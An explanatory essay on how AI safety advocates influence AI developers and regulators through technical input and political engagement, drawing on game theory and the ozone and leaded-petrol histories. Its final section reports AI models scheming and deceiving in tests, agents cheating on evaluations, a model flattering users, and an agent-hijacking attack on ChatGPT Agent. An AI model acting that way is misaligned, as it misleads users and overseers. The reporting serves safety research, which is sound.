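# Technical Input and Political Engagement: How AI Safety Advocates Can Influence Developers and Regulators

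## What counts as technical input and what counts as political engagement

AI safety advocates are the researchers, campaigners, company employees and donors who want companies to build advanced AI more safely. Their concerns range from cyberattacks to a loss of human control over AI systems. Few of them can make the key decisions themselves, so they try to influence the people who can. Technical input means giving those people knowledge, such as test results or draft rules. Political engagement means changing what a decision-maker stands to gain or lose, or who holds the office. Advocates disagree about how far knowledge alone can sway a company with money at stake, and about whether political fights are worth the drawbacks.

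### Who decides, and what advocates ask for

The company that trains an AI model makes most of the decisions about it. Frontier developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models and include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, choose what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. Several have written and published safety frameworks, which set out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards, and they can revise these policies themselves.

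Legislatures can turn such promises into legal duties, and several US states have done so. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), published by the New York State Assembly, the lead lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI called recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a warning shot. Congress could undo their work through preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Under floor preemption, the federal law sets only a minimum, and stricter state laws survive. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reported that Democrats took control of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which opposition to AI data centres helped to shape key races.

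Presidents, ministers and their departments can move faster than a legislature. In 2026, US export controls took two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, out of use for several weeks (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI had to postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and offer limited access in tiers, because officials had found capabilities in it like those that prompted the action against Anthropic. Regulators apply laws, as the European Commission's AI Office does for general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. Government AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models and advise officials but generally cannot forbid a release themselves.

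Advocates ask these bodies for a fairly stable set of measures. They want models to undergo evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, before going on sale. They want developers to publish their safety policies and test results, to report serious incidents, and to let outside auditors check their claims. Some want development of the most capable systems to slow or halt.

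Some of this costs a company little, and a test that also makes the product more reliable may pay for itself. But much of it burdens the company. Longer testing delays revenue, auditors need staff time and access to secrets, and publishing bad results can frighten customers and give critics evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* described how DeepMind and OpenAI, from about 2022, restricted what their staff could publish as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee, speaking anonymously, recalled policy, communications and legal staff checking research papers for unflattering implications. This is one person's account of one company, but it shows how commercial interests can affect what a firm discloses.

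A slowdown is the request that would hurt a company most. A company that stops while its rivals continue loses customers and staff to them, and one that continues while its rivals stop pulls ahead. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer everyone to slow down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to AI companies whose leaders were talking openly about slower progress while none could slow down alone without falling behind. The comparison holds only while each company fears losing the race more than the danger they all share.

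### The two definitions

Technical input means influencing decision-makers by supplying knowledge, such as test results, research, risk demonstrations, draft rules or expert advice. It changes what they believe or are able to do without changing what they want. For example, an official might learn that a model can help an attacker break into a power company, or receive a definition of "incident" that a court could apply.

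Political engagement works by changing what a decision-maker stands to gain or lose, or by changing who decides. It includes elections, lobbying backed by supporters, coalitions and public pressure. It requires leverage, which is the ability to help or hurt the decision-maker in a way they care about. A senator who already understands the risk may still change her vote if voting the other way could end her career.

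Belfield (2020) drew nearly the same distinction in *Activism by the AI Community*, which studies AI researchers as a political force. He analysed them in two roles that the same people can hold: as an epistemic community, meaning a network of recognised experts with an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need, and as workers with bargaining power, meaning the ability to harm an employer who does not agree to their demands.

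An advocate's act has a political component if it would still influence a decision-maker who already knew everything the advocate had to tell. It has a technical component if it would still influence the decision even if neither the advocate nor anyone the advocate could rally had votes, money, labour or publicity to give or withhold. Many acts have both. A poll showing that a senator's constituents want AI regulation is information, but it counts as political engagement because it influences her through the prospect of losing votes.

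### Three distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

Inside lobbying can be technical or political, though people often treat technical work as "inside" work and political work as "outside" work. Tresch's encyclopedia entry *Outside Lobbying* (2021) defines inside lobbying as direct interaction with policymakers and outside lobbying as indirect influence through the mobilisation of public opinion. Her list of inside tactics includes presenting research to a government, but also personal contact with members of parliament, which may involve no research at all. *Lobbying, inside and out*, a theoretical study of interest groups, counts both giving decision-makers financial contributions and giving them information as inside lobbying.

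Tresch reports that most interest groups use both routes, adding some outside tactics to their standard inside ones. In *Lobbying strategies and success*, De Bruycker and Beyers (2018) drew on media coverage and more than 200 interviews about 78 EU policy proposals. They found that outside lobbying was in itself neither more nor less successful than inside lobbying. Outside lobbying succeeded when the lobbyist's position had popular support in media debates and when the lobbyist worked in a coalition.

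Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, each with a real example.

| | Inside: through access to decision-makers | Outside: through the public |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical input** | Specialists at the UK AI Security Institute evaluate frontier models for the government | Researchers publish an agenda for work on safe and beneficial AI after a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico |
| **Political engagement** | Technology billionaires spend large sums to court President Trump's favour | Michael Trazzi spends a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices |

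The hunger strike and the British institute both appear in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the Puerto Rico agenda comes from Belfield's survey, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* mentions the money around the president. The table includes the billionaires, who are not safety advocates, to show that the definitions describe a means of influence regardless of who uses it or why.

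Visibility is a separate distinction, although some scholars, as Tresch notes, use "quiet" and "noisy" politics to mean roughly inside and outside work. Inside work can be public, as testimony at a parliamentary hearing usually is. Leverage can be private, as when a researcher tells only her manager that she will resign unless the company postpones a launch. Technical input can take the form of a published paper or a confidential memo to a minister's adviser.

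Whether an activity is political is separate from whether it is radical, and "radical" can describe either a group's agenda or its tactics. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports an experiment on the animal rights movement that varied an activist group's agenda (better farm conditions, or an end to all human use of animals) separately from its tactics (peaceful marches, or blocking traffic and dousing delivery trucks in blood). The tactics affected support for a moderate group in the same movement, while the agenda had hardly any effect. In AI, PauseAI makes a far-reaching demand, a pause in development, but bans illegal activity by its members. An academic could defend the same demand in a purely technical paper, and a well-financed election campaign could seek only a modest reporting rule.

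### Four hard cases

A public letter signed by engineers can be both technical input and political engagement. In July 2026 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The blogger Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, counted 1,224 signatures and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the text. The signatures give officials technical testimony from people who have seen the systems up close, and their number adds political pressure by making the issue harder to ignore in public. The signers also have leverage over their employers because AI specialists are hard to replace, but they need to be willing to use it. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a military contract, and within about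 two months the company announced that it would not renew the contract. Belfield attributes successes of this kind largely to the scarcity of AI talent. A letter that asks for something the employer already endorses uses little of that bargaining power.

A risk demonstration can be technical input even when its makers want to frighten people, because motives do not decide the classification. Suppose researchers place a model in an artificial scenario, record it deceiving a user, and show the recording to a legislative committee. The legislators react to what they learn about the model, and would have the same reason to react if the researchers had no members or money. If the researchers instead send the recording to voters shortly before a vote, so that legislators fear the consequences of inaction, the demonstration becomes material for political engagement.

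A demonstration counts as technical input even if it is misleading. Transformer cites researchers who warned that people already worried about AI may over-interpret signs of "scheming", meaning covert pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend. They compared the field to early research on language in apes, where confirmation bias led scientists astray. A legislator who discovers that a demonstration was exaggerated has grounds to discount the next one.

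An expert group that co-sponsors a bill is harder to classify because it provides technical input and engages politically, often in the same week and with the same staff. In California and some other states, an outside organisation can sponsor a bill alongside the legislator who introduces it. The organisation may propose the idea, help draft the text and campaign for passage. Writing a workable definition of a frontier model is technical input, as is explaining to committee staff what an evaluation can detect. Recruiting unions to endorse the bill or getting constituents to contact their legislators is political engagement. The definitions therefore apply to acts rather than organisations, and calling the whole group "technical" because it employs engineers would obscure its political work.

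Funding a super PAC is outside political engagement, even when the funder is a developer with a great deal of technical knowledge. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Anthropic helped to fund Public First, a group that spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms to support candidates who favour stricter AI regulation. Campaign advertisements do not pass the company's technical knowledge on to legislators. The money affects who sits in the legislature, and perhaps what sitting members expect to happen to them. The new rules would bind both Anthropic and companies it competes with, so its spending may express a sincere view about safety, a commercial interest, or both. An observer cannot tell which from the amount spent.

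### From expert work to politics

The field started with ideas and research. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute around 2000 and wrote about the dangers of AI that improves itself. In 2003, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrated the worry with the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that pursues a trivial goal to catastrophic lengths. From the early 2010s, people with such concerns joined DeepMind and similar companies, which offered more resources than universities. More non-profits followed, including METR, which was set up to evaluate frontier models.

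Experts also organised publicly during these years, mostly in their role as experts. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter from the January 2015 Puerto Rico conference, and several thousand AI researchers signed the principles from a 2017 conference at Asilomar. Belfield thought such efforts did well partly because the subject was new and officials were still settling its terms, which is when specialists tend to have influence. He expected their opportunity for influence to narrow, but not disappear, as the terms of debate became fixed and the issue became more political.

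Insiders had their most visible results in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included transparency requirements, the UK's institute recruited technical staff from leading companies, and the EU's AI Act included testing and disclosure rules that safety advocates inside regulatory bodies had championed. It is hard to establish how much of this the advocates caused, since other people wanted the same rules. President Trump later rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its law.

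Political work grew alongside the expert work from about 2023, as advocates began to hold protests and campaign for public support. Some had concluded that developers were "safetywashing", or using safety research to reassure people while continuing at full speed. Their opponents also organised. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others backed Leading the Future, a network of super PACs with more than $100 million to support candidates who shared its pro-AI agenda. The industry could now threaten legislators' seats, while the safety movement had relied on access and good arguments.

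Not everyone concerned about AI risk welcomed the turn. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that only a handful of advocacy organisations in Washington can put new political money to use, and that they mostly share a narrow view of tactics. He warns that newly rich AI employees who want to spend on safety could overwhelm these groups and provoke a forceful backlash. His objection allows for political work by a wider range of organisations, including ones able to reach candidates in both parties.

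## When information alone can change a decision

Advocates who want more political work usually doubt that a company with revenue at stake will take a costly precaution just because an expert has shown that it is wise. Some also think that political will is now scarcer than knowledge. Their doubt about companies rests on four premises.

1. A developer bears only part of the harm that its models could do, so its private loss is smaller than the social loss.
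2. Information changes what a developer believes, but leaves what it stands to gain or lose as it was.
3. Developers decide according to what they expect to gain or lose.
4. Political leverage changes those gains and losses, or changes who decides.

If all four premises are true, some safety measures will be worthwhile for society but not for the developer. Experts could spend years advising the developer to adopt such a measure without result, while political leverage might secure it. The premises don't establish how common such measures are, and each is open to a serious objection.

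### Objections to the premises

The people who run AI companies would be among the victims of a catastrophe, which counts against premise 1. An executive who believed that a model might kill everyone would have as much reason to stop as anybody else, and evidence can change beliefs. This objection has some force for the very worst outcomes, but much less for a cyberattack on a hospital, where the patients bear most of the damage. A company also can't lose more than it owns, however large the harm. And an executive who expects a rival to cause the same disaster anyway may see little point in holding back.

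Information rarely stays with the developer, and premise 2 does not account for this. A published test result can reach a court hearing a claim for damages, an insurer setting a premium, a customer choosing between two products, or a voter. Any of them can then make an unsafe product more expensive to sell, so the information changes payoffs indirectly, and the researcher who published it may never have lobbied anyone. This is the strongest objection to the argument, because it leaves premise 2 true only of information that reaches nobody but the developer. But the indirect effect depends on institutions. A court needs a law under which victims can sue, and customers need a safer product to switch to. People who are harmed by an AI system they never bought, and who cannot prove whose system it was, can neither sue successfully nor switch to another product.

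Companies are also less single-minded than premise 3 implies. A founder may control the votes, a safety team may have the right to delay a launch, and employees may care about strangers who will never buy the product. A test result can help these people win an argument inside the company. The premise is useful only if "payoffs" means things an outsider could estimate beforehand, such as revenue, fines and market share. Its defenders can reply that conscience and reputation are payoffs too, but then every choice would count as following payoffs and the premise would predict nothing. Under the narrower meaning, the premise is a claim about how companies usually behave, and the well-known safety measures that AI developers have not adopted are some evidence for it.

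Premise 4 is true, but lawmakers with power and no expertise can impose a bad rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that share the revenue from an AI product. A general developer builds the system and makes the first investment in its safety, then a specialist adapts it for a particular use and may add more safety. If a regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the specialist alone, the general developer can invest less, because the specialist will have to make up the difference. In one worked example, the product reaches a safety level of 0.50 with no rule, but only 0.49 when the legal minimum is 0.49. If the companies split the revenue equally, the general developer's contribution falls from 0.25 to nothing. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in their simple model, some weak minimum always backfires like this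 as long as both companies get a share of the revenue. A legislature that wanted to spare the large developers and regulate only the uses of AI could pass such a rule by a wide margin.

### What a correct belief is worth to a developer

A simple rule shows how far better information can go with a company that does follow its payoffs. The developer adopts a safety measure if:

*believed reduction in risk × private loss > cost of the measure*

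Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, of which the developer would bear $1 billion through damages and lost business. A $5 million safeguard would lower the chance of the accident by 1 percentage point, but the developer believes it would lower it by only 0.1 points. The developer therefore values the safeguard at 0.1% of $1 billion, or $1 million, and turns it down. Then an evaluation team demonstrates the true figure. The developer now values the safeguard at $10 million and adopts it, although nobody has threatened the developer or changed the law.

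Now suppose the safeguard costs $30 million. The developer still values it at $10 million after learning the truth, so it still turns the safeguard down. Society as a whole would have gained 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million.

| Cost of the safeguard | Developer believes 0.1 points | Developer believes 1 point (the truth) | Worth its cost to society? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Adopts | Adopts | Yes |
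| $5 million | Refuses | Adopts | Yes |
| $30 million | Refuses | Refuses | Yes |
| $150 million | Refuses | Refuses | No |

In this example, correcting the developer's belief changes its decision only if the safeguard costs between $1 million and $10 million. If the safeguard costs between $10 million and $100 million, something else has to change. A liability law that made the developer bear more than 30% of the harm would be enough to make the $30 million safeguard worthwhile for the developer, and so would an expected fine of more than $20 million for going without it.

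Engineers could also close the gap by finding a way to run the same safeguard for $8 million. The informed developer would then adopt it without political pressure. Premise 2 leaves out this kind of technical input, which lowers the cost of a precaution rather than changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

Accurate information can even reduce safety. A developer that wrongly believed the safeguard would achieve a 5-point reduction would value it at $50 million and pay $30 million for it. If an evaluator corrected the figure to 1 point, the developer would drop the safeguard, even though it was worth $70 million more to society than it cost.

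The rule oversimplifies the developer's choice. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI to a tenth of a percentage point, and a company that does not know whether the probability is 0.1% or 1% may decide to wait for more research.

### Two developers in a race

The rule also doesn't account for rivals. Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. Leaving danger aside, each receives 3 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it receives 4 and the other receives 1. But the danger from each developer that races reduces both payoffs by *d*, so if both race, each loses 2*d*. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

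| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 1 − *d*, 4 − *d* |
| **A races** | 4 − *d*, 1 − *d* | 2 − 2*d*, 2 − 2*d* |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 − *d* by racing. If B races, A gets 1 − *d* by slowing and 2 − 2*d* by racing. In both cases, racing is better for A when *d* is below 1, and slowing is better when *d* is above 1. B faces the same choice. At a *d* of 0.5, both companies therefore race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios saw among AI companies, and it ends once *d* is above 1.

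Evidence ends the race only if it raises both companies' estimates of *d* above 1. Research that raised their estimates from 0.2 to 0.8 would quadruple the danger they perceived without changing their behaviour. A rise from 0.8 to 1.1 would then stop them both. Anyone who judged the research by its visible effects would therefore have dismissed it when it was close to working. If A puts *d* at 1.1 but B puts it at 0.8, A slows down and B keeps racing.

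With a fine of *f* for racing, slowing is the better choice whenever *d* + *f* is more than 1. The fine must exceed 0.8 if the companies put the danger at 0.2, but only 0.2 if they put it at 0.8. So research that raises their estimate of the danger reduces the fine a government needs to stop the race, even if the research can't stop it alone. The game includes only the companies' own losses, so *d* could be well below 1 even if the public faced a far larger loss.

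A binding rule can leave the companies better off too, because it assures each of them that the other will comply. Laufer and colleagues found this effect in the supply chain they modeled, where regulation can serve as a commitment device, a way to make a promise binding. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only part of the extra revenue, so each does less than would benefit them both. They could agree to do more, but the specialist moves last and would then gain by doing less than it promised. A legal minimum for both companies prevents this. In their example, the regulator requires a safety level of 0.5 from the general developer and 1 from the finished product. Safety doubles compared with no regulation, and on an equal split of the revenue each company's profit rises from about 0.19 to 0.25.

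Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies openly call for regulation. The two companies in their model are partners, however, and their customers pay more for a safer product. Competing frontier developers are in a less favorable position. The race game gives a similar result for rivals, since an enforced rule that both slow down would give each 3 instead of 2 − 2*d*. But this holds only if the rule binds every serious competitor.

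### When officials can believe an interested expert

Officials and legislators may want the right level of safety but lack the knowledge to choose it. The people who have that knowledge usually have a stake in the decision, whether they work for a developer or for a campaign. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much such an expert can convey through cheap talk, the economists' term for claims that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check.

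In the standard example, the danger from a technology is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The expert knows *t* and the official does not. The official wants a rule whose strictness, *y*, equals the danger, so her loss is (*y* − *t*)². The expert wants the rule to be stricter by *b*, his bias, so his loss is (*y* − *t* − *b*)². If the official believed his reports, he would report *t* + *b*. She knows this and would subtract *b*, but that would give him a reason to exaggerate more, so precise reports cannot be credible.

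Vague ones can. Suppose that the expert says only "low" or "high", with the cut between them at *k*. On hearing "low", the official sets the rule at the middle of the lower range, *k*/2, and on hearing "high" she sets it at (1 + *k*)/2. For the expert to be honest, he must be indifferent between the two words when the danger is exactly *k*. The rule he wants at that point, *k* + *b*, must then lie halfway between the official's two choices:

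*k* + *b* = *k*/2 + 1/4, so *k* = 1/2 − 2*b*

With a bias of 0.1, the cut falls at 0.3, and the official sets the rule at 0.15 if the expert reports a danger below the cut and at 0.65 if he reports one above it. An expert who knows that the danger is exactly 0.3 would prefer a rule of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by lying. A third message would be credible only if the bias were below 1/12, or about 0.083. At a bias of 0.25 or more, even two messages fail because the cut would have to be at 0 or below, so the official ignores the expert and sets the rule at 0.5.

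Biased advice can still be useful. At a bias of 0.1, hearing "low" or "high" cuts the official's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. "Low" is the more informative answer because it narrows the danger to between 0 and 0.3, while "high" leaves everything from 0.3 to 1. An expert conveys more when he speaks against his own leanings. A developer that wants laxer rules would therefore convey more by admitting that a danger is high, which would narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1. This is one reason warnings from inside AI companies may carry more weight than the same warnings from a campaigner.

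When an official can check the evidence, companies' wish to look good need not prevent her from learning the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) contrasts cheap talk with models, begun by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie. Suppose every developer has a safety score from 1 to 10, and an official can verify any score she sees. The company with a 10 will publish it. The official now knows that every silent company has 9 or less, so a company with a 9 does better by publishing than by being taken for an average silent company. The same reasoning applies to the 8s, and so on down the scale, until silence amounts to admitting the worst score.

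The result depends on the official knowing that each company has a score. If some companies never ran the test, she cannot tell whether a silent company is hiding a bad score or has none. A law requiring every company to run the test would remove this uncertainty, even if it did not require publication. Without such a law, advocates can still give officials tests that their own staff can repeat, so that officials need not trust the advocates' motives. But even an official convinced by this evidence may vote the other way to keep her seat.

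### Ozone and the interests of DuPont

The Montreal Protocol is often cited as an example of science persuading governments and companies. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorine from CFCs was destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve CFC production, and in 1990 to end it by 2000.

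In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) drew on more than 35 interviews and attributed much of this to an epistemic community, the kind of expert network that Belfield later described among AI researchers. In his account, the ozone experts and sympathetic policymakers gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC producers, and helped them form their policies. The community affected the timing and strictness of the rules, chiefly by influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest producer.

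Only part of this was technical input. Haas writes that the community captured decision-making channels as well as using persuasion. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists Molina and Rowland as members, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick, senior officials at the US State Department. Experts whose allies run the negotiations have already gained some influence over who decides. Benedick also told a congressional hearing in 1987 that pending Senate bills had helped in the negotiations for a strong treaty.

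DuPont's conduct is a closer test of whether evidence was enough. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, trace it from the mid-1970s. In 1975 DuPont pledged to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but it also asked officials to wait two or three years for better science. Its customers acted sooner, beginning with Johnson Wax, which announced that it would stop using CFCs in its aerosols. Other consumer brands followed, putting up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Federal agencies then proposed to phase out most aerosol uses. The research had changed DuPont's payoffs through the people who bought spray cans, as the objection to premise 2 would predict.

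DuPont went on making CFCs for other uses. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several substitutes, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete while CFCs remained on sale. In the early 1980s new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss from 10–15% to 2–4%. The Reagan administration had little interest in further rules, and DuPont stopped funding its research on alternatives. Because the estimated danger and the threat of regulation fell together, we cannot tell from those years whether the company was responding to the science or to the politics.

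Both rose again after British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. DuPont's scientists concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss, and that September the company endorsed international limits. Its commercial position had also changed. The main CFCs no longer earned much, and an environmental manager in the CFC division thought strict US regulation was inevitable unless industry acted. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, but only if governments took CFCs off the market. The company also wanted a treaty that gave its European rivals no advantage. They had kept selling CFCs for aerosols after the US ban, and American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market as a result. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes the same change across the industry.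 Leading chemical firms first opposed a binding treaty, then supported one and competed to sell the substitutes.

In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. One of its officials told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the week was decisive, because management had in effect chosen the substitutes two years earlier. They conclude that scientific knowledge, political values and economic incentives were all necessary.

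A single case cannot establish that, because nobody can rerun the 1980s without one of the three. But DuPont's later behaviour supports them. Some of its CFC substitutes, called HCFCs, also damaged the ozone layer, though far less than CFCs did. When environmental groups called for limits on HCFCs, DuPont argued that the transition needed them and that even the possibility of regulation would discourage investment. Congress limited them anyway in 1990. DuPont was more willing to press the science on CFCs, for which it had substitutes to sell, and in 1991 its executives took the latest findings to the US government and urged a faster phase-out.

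### Leaded petrol and fifty years of delay

The first warnings about leaded petrol came about half a century before effective federal limits. General Motors and its partners began to sell petrol containing tetraethyl lead in 1923, because it stopped engines from knocking. At least 13 workers who made the additive died, according to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998). *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a 1925 speech in which the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Producers stopped for a time, but the moratorium ended in 1926, according to Needleman's *The Removal of Lead from Gasoline* (2000). None of the lawyers in the 1974 lawsuits over banning leaded petrol knew about the 1920s dispute,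 according to *Ethyl lead gas history*.

For about 50 years nearly all the money for research on lead came from industry, and most of it went to Robert Kehoe, who was also medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive. Kehoe maintained that lead was a normal part of the human body and did no harm at ordinary levels. His evidence included factory workers who did not handle the additive and villagers in Mexico, but the factory was contaminated and the villagers ate from pottery that contained lead. Almost nobody else had data to check his claims, so officials were not simply ignoring a truth they had known all along. In Crawford and Sobel's model, they were relying on an expert with a large bias and had mistaken his claims for verified ones.

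The geochemist Clair Patterson changed this in 1965. His unusually clean laboratory kept stray lead out of his samples, and he showed that modern people carried about 100 times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Needleman writes that representatives of Ethyl visited Patterson and tried to buy his support with research money. Afterwards he lost long-standing contracts with the US Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Part of the delay before 1965 was therefore a failure of technical input, and more independent research might have shortened it. But the industry's money was part of the reason such research was scarce.

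Bridbord and Hanson drafted the first federal rule to limit lead in petrol on health grounds, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in December 1973. In *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009), they call it a clear example of science affecting public policy. They have an interest in saying so, but the example is a good one. Several government departments opposed the rule, and it survived because John Sawhill, the deputy director of the White House budget office, studied the evidence and sided with the EPA without anyone having to threaten him.

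Politics also plays a large part in their account. They think the federal government probably could not have regulated lead without the EPA and the Clean Air Act of 1970, which they link to the environmental movement of the 1960s. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, went to court to force a decision, and the judges gave the EPA 30 days to make one. The lead industry then sued, and the rule took effect only in 1976. Sawhill's open mind mattered because a law had already given the agency power to act and a court had set a deadline.

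Leaded petrol lost its market mainly because new cars could not use it, though health evidence made the change faster. From the 1975 model year, new American cars had catalytic converters to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins a converter. In *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, Newell and Rogers (2003) attribute the eventual decline largely to drivers replacing their old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel.

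Information influenced the limits on lead in petrol most clearly in the 1980s, after some of the companies' interests had shifted. In 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the limits and was widely expected to relax them. In 1982 it tightened them instead. Loeb explains in *Leading the Charge* why many refiners defended rules that they had long opposed. The public was firmly against deregulation, and refiners that had already paid for equipment to make unleaded petrol did not want competitors to escape the same expense. The Centers for Disease Control also reported new findings on the health risks that year. To ease the cost for small refiners, the EPA let them buy lead allowances from refiners that did not need them.

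The EPA's economists then argued for a much lower limit. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985), in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, estimated that the benefits already exceeded the costs by $700 million in 1985, largely through lower medical and car maintenance bills. The agency reduced the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol to 0.5 in 1985 and to 0.1 in 1986. By then most refiners accepted the reasons for removing lead, and only the makers of the additive and small refineries still fought the change. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996, though not for aircraft.

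New Zealand was slow to remove lead from petrol, even with this experience to draw on and good evidence of its own. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* notes that the country's phase-down began in 1986, 14 years after the EPA's first regulatory moves. New Zealand researchers published important findings on children's health in 1988, but leaded petrol stayed on sale for another eight years.

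## Technical evidence inside AI companies

AI companies learn about dangers in their models from their own staff and from outside testers. Their findings can change a decision if the developer expects to lose more from the danger than from fixing it. But the developer usually chooses who runs the tests and who reads the results, and it decides what to do about them.

### From a test result to a changed product

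Employees run many of the tests on a new model, and some outside groups get access before its release. These include the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), METR, and Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models. METR's *Featured Research* page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon among the companies it has worked with. METR takes no payment for assessing risks, but companies give it access to models and tokens, the units of text used to measure usage. That gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with them. It can assess some models without the developer's involvement, and has done so with several from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it can't do this with models that a company keeps to itself.

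Developers also influence who sees the results. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve what non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no other editorial control. Company managers could therefore learn more than officials, insurers or customers.

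An outside tester who finds a problem has to persuade someone with the authority to act on it. OpenAI said in 2024 that a committee of its board could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns, but METR, an outside tester, has no such power over any company.

A fix costs a company more when customers like what it removes. Closing a security hole takes some engineering time and may please customers. But people enjoyed some traits of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model known for flattering its users. Transformer's *Silicon Valley should put the mask back on* cites mounting evidence that these traits caused serious harm, and a report that OpenAI's finance chief told investors that removing them had reduced engagement. OpenAI then launched GPT-5.1, which Transformer describes as designed to bring some of them back, and Transformer infers that engagement was part of the motive. If so,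 OpenAI knew of the harm but was unwilling to accept the loss of engagement.

### Problems that outside testers found

The clearest successes involve security. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two weaknesses that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit them. CAISI combined the weaknesses with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

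The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against helping people make biological weapons. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of vulnerabilities, and OpenAI changed its software and retrained its filters in response. Anthropic reported that year that, during its work with the two institutes, testers had disguised harmful requests in a code that its filters missed. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.

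In 2025, Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so often in Apollo's tests. Anthropic published the advice in the model's system card, the document that describes its testing, and said it had since fixed the underlying problem. It released a later version. Anthropic's own tests had found similar behaviour, so the company might have decided not to release the early version even without Apollo's advice.

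Apollo and OpenAI also tried to train deception out of a model. In their 2025 experiments, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model recognised more often that it was being tested, which might explain part of the improvement.

In each of these cases the tester told the developer something it did not know or had underrated, and no one needed to threaten the company. But the developers had a commercial interest in most of the fixes, since a hijacked ChatGPT Agent could have harmed paying customers. We also know about these cases largely because the companies chose to publicise them. A tester bound by confidentiality may be unable to describe a warning that a company ignored, so we cannot tell from the published cases how often companies act on bad news.

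### Safety frameworks and the pledge to pause

Safety frameworks began as an expert proposal. In 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, suggested that developers publish "responsible scaling policies", which would include the conditions under which a developer had to stop until its protections improved. Anthropic adopted the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with their own. METR has since counted twelve published frameworks and has advised developers on writing them. This is a considerable success for technical input, though governments also helped by persuading 16 companies to promise frameworks at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

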